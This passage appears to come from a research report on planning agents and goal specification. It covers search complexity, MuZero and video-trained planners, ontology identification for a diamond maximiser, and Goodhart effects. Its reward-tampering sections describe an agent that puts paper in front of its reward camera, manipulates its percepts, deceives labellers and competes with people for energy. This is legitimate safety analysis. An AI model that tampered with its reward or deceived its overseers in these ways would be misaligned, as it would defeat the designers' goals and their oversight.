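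They therefore assume that observations are at least somewhat informative. Whenever two beliefs about the hidden state differ, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fraction γ of that amount. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and a random state otherwise, has γ = 1/2. If γ is fixed, a near-optimal policy can ignore the distant past, because recent observations gradually correct any mistake in the agent's starting belief. The planning algorithm takes time of at most

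$$H\,(OA)^{C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^{4}}$$

Here S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the number of steps, ε is how far the policy may fall short of the best, and C is a constant. The running time is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size N = 1,000, the quasipolynomial N<sup>log N</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, while 2<sup>N</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>.

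These guarantees are still too weak to be practical. With 1,000 states and γ = 1/2, the theorem on forgetting guarantees an expected error below 0.01 only after about 180 steps. The agent would have to plan for every possible sequence of 180 actions and observations, and planning for 20 steps was already infeasible. Actual problems may need much less memory than the theorem allows for, but a designer can't use the theorem to tell which ones do.

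Dobson and colleagues reach a similar running time under a weaker assumption. They require a decoder that guesses the hidden state from a single observation and is right with at least some fixed probability, whatever the state is. If that probability is one half, the chance that ten guesses in a row are wrong is less than one in a thousand. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, so it keeps a probability for each time the last correct guess might have occurred. A designer can check in polynomial time whether such a decoder exists, whereas calculating the best value of γ for a given sensor is NP-hard.

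### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Golowich and colleagues also argued that no algorithm could improve much on quasipolynomial time, even with informative observations. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. According to the hypothesis, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2<sup>ε*n*</sup>.

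In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, so the hypothesis is false. The lower bounds for planning with informative observations and Dobson and colleagues' extension of them to problems with a decoder both relied on the hypothesis, so they are no longer supported. The classifications in the table still hold because they don't depend on it.

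The refutation removes the proof that subexponential algorithms are impossible for certain problems, but it does not automatically provide such algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems of this kind, such as choosing points in a network so that the chosen points are all connected. A natural way to express this as 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* variables for *n* points. The new algorithms reduce the exponent by a factor of roughly √log *n*, which doesn't make up for the extra factor of log *n*. According to the paper, no subexponential algorithm for these problems is known.

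Many lower bounds may also still hold in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues go back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in time 2<sup>*n*<sup>*a*</sup></sup> for any constant *a* below 1. They prove that results obtained by converting 3-SAT into another problem usually still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. The planning bound for observations that distinguish only between pairs of states rules out algorithms that take time 2<sup>N<sup>*c*</sup></sup> for some constant *c*. If it comes from an ordinary polynomial-time conversion, it holds under the older hypothesis too, perhaps with a smaller *c*.

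The new algorithms do have a general consequence for search. In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle (2026) considers machines that can guess an answer and then check it. An ordinary computer can simulate *t* steps of such a machine by trying every guess, which takes exponential time. Strassle shows that the simulation can always be made slightly faster than this, by about the same factor as for 3-SAT. So if a whole plan could be guessed and checked in *t* steps, an agent would never have to try every plan.

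But the saving appears only for enormous problems. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6,000</sup> variables, far more than the roughly 2<sup>266</sup> atoms in the observable universe. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. The refutation does not change a paperclip agent's planning problem.

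### How to avoid most of the search

Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. Like other practical planners, they save work in four main ways, each of which can introduce errors.

One way is to sample possible futures at random instead of listing them. The agent runs its world model many times and averages the results. In the earlier example, wire had an expected value of 90 paperclips and the machine had 128. After 100 simulated trials of each, the average for wire will typically be off by about 3 and the average for the machine by about 9, so the agent will almost certainly pick the machine. The accuracy depends on how much the results vary and how many trials there are, not on how many outcomes are possible, so a plan that is hard to evaluate exactly may be easy to evaluate roughly. But a thousand trials have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including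 a one-in-a-million disaster, so the agent will usually ignore it.

Tree search applies sampling to sequences of actions, and concentrates on the promising ones. A common rule, called UCT, is to try next the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q}(a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}}$$

The first term is the average result of action *a* so far. The second is a bonus for actions the search has tried less often, where *n(a)* is the number of times it has tried *a*, *N* is the total number of trials, and *c* is a constant the designer chooses. Suppose *c* is 1, and the search has tried one action 90 times with an average of 0.6 and another 10 times with an average of 0.5. They score about 0.83 and 1.18, so the search tries the second action next. The second action's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more, so if its average stays low, the search goes back to the first.

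The agent can also stop searching after a few steps and use a learned estimate of what the rest of the future is worth. Cutting the search from 20 steps to 5 reduces the number of histories from 10<sup>40</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. If every estimate is within 5 paperclips of the truth, the chosen action is at most 10 paperclips worse than the best one. But estimates learned from ordinary situations may be far less accurate in strange ones.

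Without a simulator, the agent has to learn its world model from data. Leike describes this as fundamentally harder than planning, where the true environment is known and the only difficulty is finding a good policy with limited computation. Errors in a learned model also accumulate. If each predicted step has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that every step is right falls to 82 per cent for a forecast of 20 steps and 37 per cent for 100 steps. A search may also favour plans because the model overestimates their value.

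Replanning after every step limits this damage. The agent carries out only the first action of its plan, observes what happens, and plans again from there. Engineers call this model predictive control. An agent that replans can recover from a wrong forecast, but each search still covers only a limited period. If it looks only a week ahead, it will not build a factory that takes a month to pay for itself, unless its value estimates include the later profits.

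### From Monte Carlo AIXI to MuZero

Joel Veness and colleagues applied these shortcuts to AIXI in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011). Their agent replaces the set of all computable environments with a large family of simple models that predict the next percept from a limited stretch of recent history. An efficient algorithm weights all these models at once, favouring simpler ones. The agent uses a version of UCT instead of comparing all possible futures. The same agent learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only part of the maze, all without being told any rules. This shows that an ordinary computer can run an agent with AIXI's structure, but only if the agent gives up nearly all of AIXI's hypotheses.

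AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, searched using the exact rules of the game. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win from each position, and the program trained the network by playing against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against the chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but its better estimates made up for the smaller search.

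MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned its own model. The model predicts only the reward, the likely best moves and the value of the position, which the search needs, and not what the board or screen will look like. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search, and set a record on a standard benchmark of 57 Atari games. It used 800 simulations for each move in the board games and 50 in the Atari games. EfficientZero, a later version that learned from far less data, beat the average score of human testers on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play.

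MuZero's original model predicted a single result for each action, so it suited games with little or no chance. A later system, Stochastic MuZero, learned to predict several possible results with their probabilities, and averaged over them in its search. It could then handle backgammon, which involves dice rolls. Its search is closer to the expected value formula, which needs the probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

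Search isn't always necessary for good play. Leike describes DQN, an earlier DeepMind system that learned the value of each action in an Atari game directly, without using a model of the game to plan. It reached at least 75 per cent of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 games. Methods without a model tend to need more data but less computation.

### Planners that learn from video

In the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design close to the one this report examines. The agent uses a world model to search for actions that minimise a cost, which measures how bad a predicted state is. Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative. LeCun proposed that the model should predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail, since details such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree rarely matter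 to a plan.

*V-JEPA 2*, by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta (2025), put part of this design into practice. They trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, so that it could predict the effects of an arm's movements. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then works as follows:

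1. It proposes 800 possible movements and predicts the summary of the scene that would follow each one.
2. It scores each movement by how close the predicted summary is to the summary of the goal picture.
3. It proposes new movements similar to the best ones, and repeats this ten times.
4. The robot carries out the winning movement, takes a new picture, and plans again.

Each movement took about 16 seconds to plan. In laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, the arms always reached a given position. They picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. The planner applied a simple form of the expected value recipe to physical objects, but it looked only one movement ahead. For the longer tasks, people did the long-range planning by supplying pictures of the intermediate stages.

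Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), deals with much longer tasks. It learned a model of the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside the model without playing the real game. Finding a diamond from the start of a game takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, an important tool along the way, in 29 per cent of games, and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. It searched during training, by trying out actions in the model and adjusting its policy towards those that earned more reward, and doesn't search when it plays.

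### Moving the planning into a predictor

A theoretical version of AIXI makes a similar exchange. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Elliot Catt and colleagues define an agent called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions the way AIXI predicts its environment. AIXI works out the best action at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI works out only the best action now, assuming that it will afterwards behave as it predicts. It learns about its own behavior from the choices it makes, so its predictions improve along with its policy. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's.

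In the choice between the safe action and the button that may be broken, AIXI with three steps left values pressing the button at 1.67 and the safe action at 1.5, because it will keep pressing if the button works. If Self-AIXI has always taken the safe action, and predicts that it will do so again after one press, it values pressing at only 1/3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.33, so it never finds out whether the button works. If it instead predicts that it would respond sensibly to the result, it gets the same answer as AIXI without searching over its later actions. How well Self-AIXI plans therefore depends on how well it has learned to predict a good planner.

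The agent in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* goes further, because it has no model of its environment to plan in and takes the action with the highest predicted total reward. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually performs within any chosen margin of the best policy if its hypotheses include a correct one. Neither agent can run on a real computer, since each relies on a universal predictor. But the proofs show that a system can match AIXI's behaviour in the long run without comparing long sequences of actions when it acts, so a designer who inspected such a system might not find a search over plans.

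### From board games to a paperclip factory

Computational complexity doesn't prevent an agent from planning better than people. The same theorems apply to human planners, who can't find optimal policies for hard problems either. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, although its search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible games. An agent could be enormously capable without ever finding the best plan, if its plans were usually good and better than its competitors'.

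It is much less certain how well this works outside games. A year has over 31 million seconds, so an agent that made paperclips and chose an action every second could not search through a year step by step. It would need to plan in larger units, such as "order wire" or "hire an engineer", and work out the details later. Twenty steps of two or three weeks each cover about a year. People plan this way, and LeCun's proposal includes this kind of planning, but he considered learning suitable units an unsolved problem.

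The agent would also need a way to come up with candidate actions. A chess program can list every legal move, usually a few dozen, but nobody can list every business plan, so the agent could compare only the plans its search proposes. Its model would have to cover laws, as well as suppliers and rival companies that react to what it does and may try to mislead it. A search method's success in Go is weak evidence of how well it would work in business, because Go has fixed rules and a program can easily play huge numbers of practice games.

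People also defined the scores that these systems used. The rules of chess define a win, video games keep a running score, and the robot arms compared the scene with a picture taken by a person. V-JEPA 2's planner would have given the same score to any arrangement that its model represented in the same way as the goal picture. A paperclip maximiser would still need a rule for counting paperclips, which AIXI's definition does not provide.

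## Can the chosen quantity be located in the agent's model of the world?

A rule for counting paperclips is harder to write because the word "paperclip" is vague. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the same problem with a goal that chemistry can define. The task is to specify a program that, on an impossibly large computer, would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. Any nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, and it counts as diamond while it has covalent bonds (shared electrons) with exactly four other carbon atoms. Utility is the time each atom spends as diamond, added up over all carbon atoms.

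This definition is precise, but it doesn't quite match the ordinary meaning of "diamond". Each molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has one carbon atom bonded to four others, so a tank of neopentane scores above zero. But only one in five of its carbon atoms counts, compared with nearly all of those in a large diamond, so a maximiser would still make diamonds. Arbital accepts any precise definition, as long as people would recognise whatever scores highest as diamond.

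In the simplest version of the problem, the computer is separate from the physical world, so nothing can damage it, and the agent meets no other agents like itself. Arbital describes even this version as unsolved. If that is right, the complexity of human values is not the only reason it is hard to give a machine a goal. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* divides the remaining difficulty into two parts. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and may not know how the agent's model represents them.

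### Why AIXI can't count diamonds

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program. People can interpret its output because they know which numbers stand for which pixels of the webcam image, but they don't know how to interpret what happens inside the program. Suppose two programs both predict that the camera will show a sparkling stone at noon. One might store a position for every atom in the room, while the other stores only formulas for how patterns of light change. A rule that found the diamonds in the first program would find nothing in the second, or give a meaningless result.

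Arbital gives a more extreme example. A program might predict AIXI's percepts by simulating a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and for some reason works out what AIXI will see next. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to find this civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would help only if the civilisation had already calculated how much diamond there was in AIXI's world. Asking for pictures of diamonds instead would fail, as counting paperclips in camera images does, because the agent could put a picture in front of the camera.

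### A universe made only of atoms

One possible repair allows only hypotheses in which diamonds are easy to find. Arbital imagines programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum mechanics. They build an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulations of universes made of classical atoms, in one standard format. The entry for each atom gives its type (6 for carbon) and lists the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts every carbon atom whose list consists of exactly four carbon atoms. The carbon in methane doesn't count, because its list has four hydrogen atoms, and neither does the carbon in graphite, which is bonded to only three others. A fixed rule converts simulated light into webcam data, so the agent can compare each simulated universe with what it sees.

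This would work in a world whose contents were a list in a known format, such as Minecraft, where the game program records every diamond a player holds. Our universe is not like that, and AIXI-atomic would find this out as soon as it saw the results of quantum experiments.

A universe of classical atoms can't explain those results directly, but it can contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic can consider only universes of classical atoms, so the simplest hypothesis that fits its evidence will probably include such a computer. The agent will then try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the imagined computer. Arbital says that it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds here.

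Letting the agent consider quantum universes would not help if the utility function still counted atoms of type 6. Suppose the agent gives a quantum universe a probability of 99.9999 per cent and a classical universe running a simulation a probability of one in a million. It can take an action that would make a million tonnes of diamond in the quantum universe and none in the classical one, or an action that would make one gram in the classical universe and none in the quantum one. The utility function detects no type-6 atoms in the quantum universe, so both actions score zero there. The agent therefore chooses the second action, for an expected millionth of a gram.

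Programmers could use quantum fields instead of atoms, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something more fundamental. The agent might also lose track of diamonds long before it discovered new physics. A practical agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it would sometimes change how it represents things just to save computation. Each change could break a rule that searched the model for a particular symbol.

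To a person who learns nuclear physics, it seems obvious to decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. It can require a choice, because someone who discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon. *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons in its definition, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have specified this in advance. The agent could ask its programmers if it had a reliable way to locate them in the new model, but this is the same problem as locating carbon.

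### Translating a goal into a new ontology

An agent's ontology is the set of things that exist in its world model. When a better model replaces the one used to define the agent's goal, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If its new model is a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, the agent can't evaluate its plans until it translates the goal into the new model's terms.

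Arbital lists no candidate formula for this translation, but de Blanc proposes one for very simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, and specifies how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and what the agent will sense in each state. The translation matches every state *s* of the new model with states *s′* of the old one, using probabilities φ(s′ | s). The utility of a new state is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

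$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let either model be used in place of the other. The agent should be able to translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensations. A computer searches for the translations that minimize the total mismatch.

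He tested this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four places and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of the search is below, with its implications for the original goal and for a different goal, standing in the old third place.

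| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still correctly goes to the right-hand end, but the last column shows a possible problem. The old third place was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor these are different places, and the method chooses the one nearer the right end. A designer might have meant the other, and neither model contains information about which one the designer meant.

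De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. The translation needs a number for every pair of old and new states, so no one could write it out for a factory that takes 300 yes-or-no facts to describe. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Because it matches states by what they predict, it would probably count a new kind of imitation diamond as diamond if the imitation passed every test that the old model covered.

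### Maximising a reward signal

A designer can avoid ontological crises by defining the goal in terms of percepts, as AIXI does, because percepts stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers want changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its percepts before they reach it. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent thinks the box exists with probability *p*, and honest work would bring an average reward of *r* if it does. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if honest work would earn a perfect reward whenever there was no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

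$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If honest work yields 0.5, being 67 per cent sure that the box exists is enough for the agent, and if honest work yields 0.9, being 91 per cent sure is enough. The agent can become sure enough by investigating.

Replacing the reward with a different function of the percepts doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is to observe a certain result will program the box to show that result, and an agent that wants to predict its percepts will program a sequence that is easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone, because it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself. These arguments are mostly informal, but the one about reward needs little more than the inequality above.

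The delusion box is part of the set-up, but in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would look for something like it unprompted. Their account for general readers, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Every reward so far has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent has two explanations of what it should maximise. It can test them by holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the idea that reward follows the box.

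An agent that plans far ahead risks little by running the test compared with what it could gain. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 a step, and the agent has 1,000 steps left. If reward follows the camera, the agent can use a paper marked "1" to earn 1,000 in total instead of 600. If reward follows the box, the agent wastes one step and gets 599.4. The test is worthwhile if the agent gives the camera explanation a probability of more than about 0.15 per cent. With only two steps left, the probability would have to be more than about 43 per cent.

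After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible. More energy can always reduce the risk of damage to the camera, so the agent would compete with people for energy. If the designers had been rewarding it for diamonds, it would make no more of them than it needed to protect the camera.

### Six assumptions

In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions and discusses how each might fail.

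| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do | It might never form hypotheses about where reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its design might make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no strong initial bias against the idea that reward depends on the physical signal | It might have seen nothing but chess positions |
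| Testing the two explanations costs little, whichever is true | It might care only about the next few steps |
| If nobody can show that a feat is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it | People might seal it in a room that it can't affect the world from |
| It can beat a weaker agent at any game that is possible to win | People might never build anything so capable |

Cohen's chess example shows that a reward-maximising program need not interfere with its reward. For a program that knows only chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. But he argues that useful agents will have to model the real world, where the explanations are closer in complexity. As a rough personal judgement, he gives a 10 per cent chance, which he calls optimistic, that every dangerously advanced agent made by careless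 developers would happen to break at least one assumption.

Designers can also break an assumption on purpose. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that exchanges text with a human operator in a sealed room. It cares only about reward during the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, it has received all the reward it cares about. This agent could give good advice about making diamonds, but it would not care whether anyone took it.

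Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the more basic objection that we should not expect training with rewards to produce reward optimisers. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would rather get the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which make a network more likely to repeat actions that earned reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

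Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must find out what earns reward in each game and then pursue it. The example shows that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. It is weaker evidence that the agent would prefer reward to the task in other settings, though Cohen thinks the agent would discover that the same strategy worked there too. Turner's objection doesn't apply to a planner like AIXI, which compares actions only by their predicted reward.

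In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask when an agent has an instrumental goal of tampering with its reward process. In one design that Cohen discusses, the agent judges every possible future by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. Cohen objects that the agent could still tamper with the observations the function takes as input. He says the proposed remedy requires a known environment, and nobody can write a perfect model of the real world by hand.

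### Utility computed from the model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests that the agent should learn a model first and then compute utility from what the model says about the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and it is this belief about the dogs that satisfies him. If *h* is the history so far, *q* the most probable model, and *z* a possible history of the model's hidden states, the utility of *h* is

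$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The history includes the agent's own actions, so an agent that has just put a photograph of 1,000 paperclips in front of its camera has good evidence that the paperclips aren't there.

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has a sensor that shows a yes-or-no fact about its environment. The fact's value is reset at random every four steps. The agent scores a point whenever its last action matches that value. It can predict the fact on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875 points per step. It could also overwrite its sensor, but then it would lose track of the fact and average only 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone. If the score depended on the sensor reading instead, the agent could overwrite the reading to match its last action and score 1 every time.

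Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so it would have less reason to protect its sensors. But the examples show that a utility function computed from a model can remove the motive for self-delusion.

The method still needs a way to find the right part of the model. The designer writes the utility function before the agent learns the model, so the designer can only describe what to look for. In Hibbard's other example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed" by either of two sensors, and only one of the model's three variables fits it. For the real world, he suggests descriptions made of text, images and recordings, and assumes that an algorithm can match them to the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. He expects designers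 to know enough about the physical world to choose descriptions that work. AIXI-atomic's programmers would have expected their description of carbon to work, because it fitted everything they had observed.

### Concepts that a network has learned

A neural network that predicts the world well might already have a concept of diamond, which the designer could use instead of writing a definition. Arbital considers the related hope that the best explanation of the agent's percepts would contain diamond as a natural category, expressed in a language that programmers could search. They might find the category by its structure, as something whose parts each bond to four similar parts in a tetrahedron, or by its effects, as whatever causes pictures of diamonds.

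Looking for the cause of a picture is difficult because a picture has many causes, including the stone, the light and the photographer's decision to take it. Labels have a similar problem. Suppose a jeweller labels 1,000 stones and mistakes 20 imitations for diamonds. The concept "diamond" fits 980 of the labels, whereas "stone that this jeweller would call a diamond" fits all 1,000. A network that learned the second concept would predict the labels better, and an agent that maximised it might do best by deceiving jewellers. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument has the same structure, with the reward in place of the label.

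One response is to treat rewards and labels as evidence about the goal rather than as the goal itself. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx compares reward to the signal from the retina, which the brain uses to judge an object's distance. The judgement is about the object, and someone who knows that a picture is an optical illusion can discount the signal. Similarly, an agent could discount a reward that it had manufactured. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* makes the related formal point that an agent can't manipulate the learning process if its actions can't influence what it learns about its goal. Learning the goal is then like learning any other fact.

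This removes the motive for tampering only if the agent starts with the assumption that reward is evidence of something else. The agent can't learn this from experience because, as Cohen and colleagues argue, no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers. The designers would have to build in the assumption and specify what the reward is evidence of. For a diamond maximiser, that specification would have to refer to diamonds.

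An unsigned comment on Arbital's article argues that the problem arises only because people try to write the definition by hand. Whatever process taught the agent a concept could keep adjusting it as the agent's beliefs about physics changed. People are some evidence for this view, since jewellers and chemists continued to recognise diamonds after physicists discovered nuclei, neutrons and quarks, without having to translate a utility function. But people also correct one another's use of words, and an agent acting alone might have nobody to correct its concept. The commenter still thinks that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

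The robot planner V-JEPA 2 shows that a learned representation can serve as a target, since it moved cups to match a goal picture without anyone defining when a cup is in the right place. However, the target was a summary of what the camera would see, so the planner resembles Ring and Orseau's agent whose goal is to observe a certain result. Holding the goal picture in front of the camera might have scored as well as moving the cup, but the planner had no opportunity to do this because it looked only one movement ahead and could only move a robot arm.

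To use a concept such as "diamond" in the same way, a designer would have to find it inside the network and apply it to predicted states of the world, including states that no camera would show. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, might help. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* suggests that people could use it to give feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as well as its behaviour, for example by lowering the reward if they found it planning to deceive them. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, and detecting a plan to deceive would not show that a concept was accurate enough to maximise.

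If the concept is learned, the designer could write down the whole program, including every number in the network, without knowing exactly which objects the concept covers. Testing the concept on ordinary stones would help, but a maximiser would search for whatever arrangement of matter scored highest on it, which might be nothing like the stones tested.

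## Does stronger search deliver more of the chosen quantity?

An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less value than it estimated. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the agent has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. It occurs even if the agent is as likely to underestimate any given option as to overestimate it, because picking the highest estimate favors options that the agent has overestimated.

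In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options all have a true value of 0, and the error in each estimate follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment shrinks when the true values differ. It averages 0.54 if they are one unit apart and 0.07 if they are three units apart, according to a 2007 correction that replaces wrong figures in the original paper. The agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time with one-unit gaps and 98 per cent of the time with three-unit gaps.

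### What a wider search gains

Now suppose the true values vary too. Each option's value V and the error X in its estimate are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution. The agent sees only the estimate U = V + X. The average true value of an option with estimate *u* is

$$E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u=\frac{u}{2}$$

where the two σ² terms are the variances of the values and the errors, both 1 here. The best-looking of 10 options has an expected estimate of about 2.2, so its expected true value is about 1.1. For 1,000 options the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The wider search disappoints the agent by more, but it also delivers more. With perfect estimates, the best of 1,000 options would be worth about 3.2, so the errors cost the agent about 30 per cent of what it could have had.

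Halving every estimate removes the bias. The same one of the 10 options still comes top, but the correction can change whether the agent takes it. If the agent could have 1.5 for certain, it would wrongly gamble if it used the raw estimate of 2.2, but would take the certain 1.5 if it used the corrected estimate of 1.1. When some estimates are less reliable than others, the correction shrinks them more, which can also change the ranking. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while an estimate of 4 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.8.

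### Errors with heavier tails

The result depends on how common very large errors in the estimates are. A distribution has a heavy tail if extremes are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses an agent that accepts only options with estimated values above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to that of an option picked at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and the true values have no upper limit, the average grows without limit as the threshold rises.

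For example, suppose the values are still normally distributed, but the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*² for every *x* above 1. The table compares the best-looking option under the two kinds of error.

| Options compared | Normal errors: estimate | Normal errors: true value | Heavy-tailed errors: estimate | Heavy-tailed errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 18 | 0.3 |
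| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 180 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,800 | 0.003 |

An error of 180 is unusual but far more likely than a value of 180, which is practically impossible under a bell curve. We therefore learn almost nothing about the option's value from an estimate that high.

Search can also backfire without heavy tails. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes a case in which all the errors are normally distributed but larger for bad options. Safe options make up 39 per cent of the candidates, with a true value of 0.8 and a typical error of 0.2. Another 1 per cent are unsafe options that a safety filter wrongly lets through, with a true value of 0.2 and a typical error of 1. The filter correctly rejects the other 60 per cent. Among 100 candidates, the highest-scoring safe option scores about 1.2, and the one unsafe option that passes the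 filter usually scores less. Among 1,000, the highest-scoring safe option scores about 1.4 and the highest-scoring of the ten unsafe ones about 1.7, so the agent usually picks an unsafe one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on the value. The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart, and to the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. If values and errors are normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the average value of options scoring above a high threshold *m* is roughly

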